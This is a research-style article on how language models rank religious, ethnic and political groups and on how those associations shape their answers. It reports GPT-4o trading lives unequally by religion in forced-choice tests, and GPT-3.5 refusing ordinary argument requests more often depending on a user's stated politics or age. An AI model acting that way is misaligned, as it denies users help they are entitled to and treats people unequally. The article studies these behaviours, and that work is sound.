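Black and white raters agreed about which group is more traditional but not about which is more conservative. The disagreement may be due to chance, since there were few Black raters and they placed the two groups less than 4 points apart. Male and female raters disagreed about whether women or men are more conventional, and about which are more religious.

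Black and white raters disagreed more on warmth. White raters described Black people as colder, more threatening and less likable than white people, while Black raters described Black people as warmer, more benevolent and more likable than white people. The model's order matched the white raters' on all three scales.

Averaging all raters together gives the largest group the most influence. It is better to calculate the model's rank correlation with each group of raters separately, with enough raters in each to tell real disagreement from noise. For a ranking of religions, this would mean having Catholics, Muslims and atheists each rate all the groups, including their own. If the model agrees with atheists about Catholics but not with Catholics about themselves, a single overall correlation would not show it.

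## What the lowest-ranked groups show about learned bias

Human data can show that a model ranks a group too low, but not how the group got there. At least five things could put a group at the bottom of a ranking on traditional values, and each has its own test:

| Possible reason | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The group really is less traditional | Survey its members | Their own answers also put the group last |
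| The training text portrays it that way, accurately or not | Score sentences about the group from the training text | The model's score follows the text even where the members' answers differ |
| The model has seen little about the group | Count how often the text mentions it, and add invented groups to the ranking | The group's scores vary as much as those of the invented groups |
| Safety training pulls some answers to the midpoint or to a refusal | Compare the model before and after that training | The group changes place |
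| The wording or the list of groups produced the place | Reword the question and change the other groups | The group leaves the bottom |

Several of these can be true at once. If atheists are less traditional than other people, and writers describe them accurately, then a survey and the training text will both rank them last. The model's low ranking of them is a learned bias only if it comes from training and atheists' own survey answers don't support it.

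### Non-religious people on Tradition

Non-religious people are the clearest case for the tests. In Lee's study, personas without a religion came last on Tradition by a wide margin, 1.28 points below Protestants.

Some of the gap is probably real, because Schwartz's Tradition covers the customs of a culture or a religion, and people without a religion have only the first. But Lee's scores come only from models, so they can't show how large the gap should be. A researcher could calculate the human gap from the European Social Survey, which asks people about their religion and includes a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire. If non-religious people scored 0.6 points below Protestants on a comparable scale, the models would have the order right, but their gap would be roughly twice as large as the human one.

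Training text could cause this kind of exaggeration even if every sentence in it were true. Writers tend to mention that someone is an atheist when the subject is religion, as in a dispute over school prayer, but seldom when the same person is cooking a family recipe for New Year. The text would therefore contain many examples of atheists rejecting customs and few of atheists keeping them.

Testing this requires the training text, which most companies keep private, but the developers of OLMo, an open model, publish theirs. A researcher could collect that text's sentences about atheists, score how traditional each one makes them sound, and compare the average with survey answers. A researcher could also train a copy of the model on extra stories in which atheists keep up family customs. If the copy then rated atheists as more traditional but its ratings of other groups stayed the same, this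 would show that its ratings depend on such text, but it wouldn't prove that the original text caused atheists' low ranking.

A shortage of text is the least likely reason for atheists' low rank. They are not an obscure group, and a model that knew little about them should give unstable scores. Yet atheists came last in both Lee's and Han's results, which used different models and questionnaires. A shortage is more plausible for small groups such as the Druze. If a model's "traditional" ratings for several invented peoples ranged from 35 to 65 depending on the wording, and its ratings for the Druze varied just as much, the Druze's rank would be poor evidence of a stereotype. The test needs more than one invented name because a name can sound old-fashioned.

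Safety training usually pulls scores towards the middle of the scale. This can put a group last when the other groups all score above the middle, though it should raise a group that would otherwise score very low. Suppose a model scores seven religions between 70 and 90, but gives an eighth 50 because its training discourages generalising about that group. The eighth religion comes last, although 50 was only a way of not answering. The risk is probably greater when the model rates groups one at a time. When Khan and colleagues had models judge application letters, the ratings clustered more tightly around neutral for single letters than for pairs.

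Lee's figures don't rule out this explanation, because the non-religious average of 2.48 is almost exactly the midpoint of one of the paper's two answer scales. Han's study makes it less likely. GPT-4o's Tradition score fell by 0.51 when it answered as an atheist, but noncommittal answers should have kept the score close to its level without a persona.

The list of groups certainly contributed to the low rank of non-religious people. Lee's team compared seven religions with "none", and non-religious people might rank in the middle of a list that also included teenagers, punks and software engineers. The questionnaire may have contributed too, because one of its three Tradition items combines family customs with religious ones. A persona with no religion could score low on that item even if it kept every family custom. Scoring the three items separately would show whether this happened. Changing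 the label would also help, since "atheist", "not religious" and "secular Jew" describe different people.

On this evidence, the models are probably right to rank non-religious people last on a list of religions. The size of the gap is more likely than the last-place ranking to reflect a learned bias.

### From a low place to a harmful assumption

Calling a group "less traditional" isn't hostile, and many atheists would agree with the description. But a model can cause harm when it applies the group's average to one person. Suppose a user mentions that she is an atheist and asks for help planning her grandmother's funeral. If the response treats her as having no family traditions, it might suggest a modern "celebration of life" and include no question about the hymns her family sings at every funeral.

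Groups ranked high face the same risk. If a model treats every Catholic as conservative, a Catholic who wants a speech in favour of open borders might get a half-hearted draft. A Muslim student who asks about contraception might get a lecture on modesty instead of an answer. Left-wing believers are especially at risk, because the model could wrongly infer from their religious practice that their politics are conservative.

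Such mistakes could be common, because even groups with very different averages overlap, and real people probably overlap more than Lee's personas did.

Hostility should be measured separately because it doesn't follow the ranking. Muslims rank near the top on Tradition in both Lee's and Han's results. But in an earlier test, a model wrote violent continuations more often for a prompt about Muslims than for the same prompt about other religions, where 5 to 15 per cent of continuations were violent. Later researchers found that the bias still appeared with common Muslim names after training had corrected openly biased answers.

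### Rankings of the worth of lives

A low rank does look hostile when the ranking is of whose lives are worth most. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) published the best-known rankings of this kind, by nationality and by religion, in *Utility Engineering*. They asked a language model which of two outcomes it would prefer, such as saving 600 Christians or 500 Muslims from terminal illness, and let it answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted Thurstone's model to the choices to give each outcome a "utility", a number for how strongly the language model prefers it.

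To compare groups, they fitted a curve for each one:

utility of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b

Because of the logarithm, going from 1 to 10 people adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. Comparing two groups' curves gives an exchange rate between them. For example, if a is 0.5 for both atheists and Christians, while b is 1.00 for atheists and −0.15 for Christians, then saving one atheist has a utility of 1.00. Saving N Christians has the same utility when 0.5 × ln(N) − 0.15 = 1.00, so N is about 10.

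The numbers in this example are invented, but the result is close to what the team reported for GPT-4o, which traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist's life.

Such a ratio depends on both the slope of the curves and the gap between the groups. If the slope in the example were 1 instead of 0.5, the same gap would give a ratio of about 3. So a modest preference between groups produces a large exchange rate when a model's choices hardly respond to the number of people saved.

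Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, changed the punctuation, relabelled the options and placed the questions among software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across all these versions.

However, the model had to choose in every version. When Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o answer "No preference", its ranking of nationalities disappeared, so stable utilities don't necessarily mean that a model ranks lives when it can decline to.

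The prompt is also ambiguous. A model could treat "600 Christians are saved" and "500 Muslims are saved" as two pieces of news, and prefer one without implying that anyone else should die. A reader reran the experiment with the published code, but changed each option to also state how many people from the other group would die. The exchange rate for GPT-4o fell from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4, which may not differ from equality given the noise. Muslims still ranked above atheists, and atheists above Christians. The order may therefore be more stable than the ratios, which attracted most of the attention.

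Newer models rank the groups differently. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* (2025), the blogger Arctotherium used a similar method and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked lives, from most to least valued, in the order Jewish, Muslim, atheist, Hindu, Buddhist, Christian. The ratios were much smaller than those for race or immigration status. DeepSeek V3.1 also valued Jews and Muslims more than Christians and Buddhists, but it put atheists among the less valued groups. Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that came close to treating people equally by race and sex. In a follow-up, Arctotherium (2025) also reported consistent discrimination by political affiliation. These reruns keep much of the original method, so the objections to forced choice and ambiguous wording probably apply to them too.

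None of these lists measures attributed values, because the prompts include no questions about what the people in each group believe or which customs they keep. A group can rank low on Tradition without the model placing a low value on its members' lives. In Han's study, GPT-4o gave its lowest Tradition scores when answering as an atheist, below every religious persona. Yet it valued an atheist's life above a Christian's.

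It is also unclear whether such preferences affect a model's other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers first had each model choose between outcomes and fitted a ranking to its choices. For religions, the rankings correctly predicted an average of 98.6 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

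The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome, such as saving people of a particular religion or nationality, if the model's entry won. For each task, a model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of three language models picked the better entry without seeing the outcomes.

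Excluding ties, the entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The panel could detect differences in quality, because entries won 76.8 per cent of the time when the models were explicitly told to make an effort. The models also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something plainly harmful.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the models don't pursue these preferences as goals. This is good evidence against the more alarming interpretations of the exchange rates. It is weaker evidence against unequal treatment, since a model could give an atheist worse advice without trying to save or harm atheists.

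### When nobody asks for a ranking

Researchers can test whether a model's associations affect its ordinary answers by giving it the same request with different information about the user. Unlike a questionnaire, this method doesn't mention the trait being studied, and it measures something users would experience.

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, applied it to guardrails, the restrictions that make a chatbot refuse some requests. They tested GPT-3.5, the free version of ChatGPT at the time, with more than 225,000 requests. Each conversation began with the user's short self-introduction, which GPT-3.5 had written to fit a label such as "conservative" or "Black American". The user then asked for a left-wing argument, a right-wing argument, or information that ChatGPT is supposed to withhold. They kept only requests that the model refused for some users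 and not for others. GPT-4o classified the replies, counting a polite change of subject as a refusal.

When users stated their politics, GPT-3.5 refused far more requests for the other side's arguments:

| Request | Refusals, liberal users | Refusals, conservative users |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing argument | 76% | 44% |
| Left-wing argument | 40% | 68% |

This difference gave the team a way to measure how conservative the model treats users who state only their age, gender or ethnicity. They compared each user's refusal rates, request by request, with the average rates for openly conservative and openly liberal users:

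guardrail conservatism = correlation with conservative users' refusals − correlation with liberal users' refusals

A group's score is the average of its five users' scores. If a user's refusals correlate at 0.5 with those of conservatives and at 0.7 with those of liberals, that user's score is −0.2, so the model treats the user more like a liberal.

GPT-3.5 treated users aged 55 to 64 as the most conservative age group and those aged 13 to 17 as the least. Among ethnic groups, it treated White users as the most conservative and Black users as the least, with Asian-American and Hispanic users in between. It also treated men as more conservative than women. These rankings all match a Pew Research Center survey of registered American voters, so the model seems to have learned real political differences. It also tended to treat fans of an American football team as more conservative if the team's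 real fans leaned Republican, with a correlation of 0.42.

"More conservative" is relative here, because all ten scores the paper prints for Asian-American and Hispanic users are below zero, meaning closer to the liberal pattern. The highest, −0.054, belongs to a Cuban American. Cuban Americans lean Republican more than other Hispanic Americans, but this score comes from a single biography.

An association that is accurate for a group can still lead to unfair treatment. GPT-3.5 refused more right-wing requests from teenagers than from older users, so a conservative teenager preparing for a school debate would get less help than a 60-year-old conservative. A questionnaire could have shown that the model associates youth with liberal politics, but not that it might refuse a young user's request because of that association.

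The biographies make it hard to be sure what the model was responding to. GPT-3.5 wrote them, and they contain its clichés. For example, only the women mention their gender. The team checked the biographies by hand and avoided sets with obvious problems, including one in which White users took pride in "White Southern traditions". Subtler hints about politics could remain, and the model may have reacted to those instead of the group's name. The score is also indirect because it includes refusals of requests that have nothing to do with politics. Two groups could have similar refusals without the model associating them with the same beliefs. The study covers one old model and no religious groups.

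Many users reveal less about themselves than these biographies do. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) studied conversations in which the user might mention only a favourite food, drink or hobby, or a character trait. A model may guess the user's background from such details and adapt its answers, which the researchers call implicit personalisation. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and tested three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The study covered groups defined by age, gender, race and social class, but not by religion or politics.

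To detect whether a model had guessed a user's group, the team trained probes to recognise the group from the model's internal vectors. When users mentioned stereotypically Asian interests, the probe for Gemma classified 98.8 per cent of them as Asian, compared with 7.4 per cent in neutral conversations. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 per cent and zero.

When asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2 per cent of the time. Some of these guesses appeared in responses to indirect requests. For example, after a conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival of their own culture, and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A questionnaire could easily miss such an assumption because it relies on direct questions.

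The probe figures probably overstate how often models guess on their own. The researchers got the vectors by inserting the sentence "I think the race of this user is", which prompts the model to guess. The answers to indirect requests are better evidence about ordinary use, and they changed significantly only for some groups and models.

Users can't always prevent a wrong guess by stating who they are. When their interests didn't fit the stereotype of their stated gender, the probe for Llama gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of conversations. Gemma's answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often.

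Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the guesses by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for the desired group to the model's vectors, much as Wu's team had done to change how warmly a model wrote. For users who had stated their identity, the correction made the stated group the most probable guess in more than 77 per cent of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. When the multiple was too large, the answers got worse until they contained only the group's name.

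For users who had stated nothing, the team pushed the vectors towards "no information" instead. This mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often, possibly because the probe learned "no information" from short greetings, which the model represents differently from a long conversation about hobbies.

The same approach might help an atheist who tells the model that she keeps her family's customs, but it would do little for someone who only mentions that she doesn't go to church. Users of closed models would also depend on the provider to apply it.

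A user's occupation can also influence a model's moral judgements. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, simulated users with 20 occupations, from judges and teachers to debt collectors. Each user named their occupation once and discussed their work over four messages without giving a moral opinion. The user then asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how wrong one of ten acts was, such as killing, cheating or breaking the law. The study repeated each combination of occupation and act 30 times with each of two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for a total of 12,000 conversations.

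The average rating for breaking the law differed by 36.2 points between the occupations with the strictest and most lenient ratings in GPT-4.1 mini, and by 21.7 points in Gemini. Debt collectors, repossession agents and casino pit bosses tended to get stricter ratings than average, while community organisers got more lenient ones. Gemini gave killing an average rating of 99.5, which left little room for differences between occupations. The user's occupation accounted for 11 to 73 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the act and the model.

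Respect for the law is related to authority, one of the binding foundations. The models may therefore associate debt collectors with more respect for authority than community organisers, and adjust their answers to match. But the ratings are the models' own, and there are simpler explanations. For example, a conversation about recovering debts is full of rules and obligations, which could make any answer that follows it stricter.

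The design can't separate these possibilities. Each occupation seems to have had a single script, so one unusual phrase could affect all 30 repetitions and make a chance difference look systematic. Using several scripts for each occupation would reduce this risk. The study also has no neutral user for comparison, because in pilot tests the models assumed a profession even when the user hadn't mentioned one. It therefore shows that ratings differ between occupations, but not whether debt collectors get unusually strict answers or community organisers unusually lenient ones.

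None of these studies had the model rank the groups on a questionnaire as well, so they can't show whether a group's place in such a ranking predicts how the model treats its members. A researcher could test this by having a model rate how "traditional" each of 40 groups is, then simulating users who mention belonging to one of the groups and ask for help planning a family celebration. The researcher would count the traditional customs in each plan and calculate the rank correlation between these counts and the ratings.

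A strong correlation would link the ranking to ordinary advice, but it wouldn't prove harm, since some users may want what their group usually wants. A test for harm would have half of the users also describe what they want. For example, an atheist might ask for every one of her grandmother's Christmas customs. If her plan still included fewer customs than the plan for a Catholic with the same wishes, the stereotype would be overriding her request.
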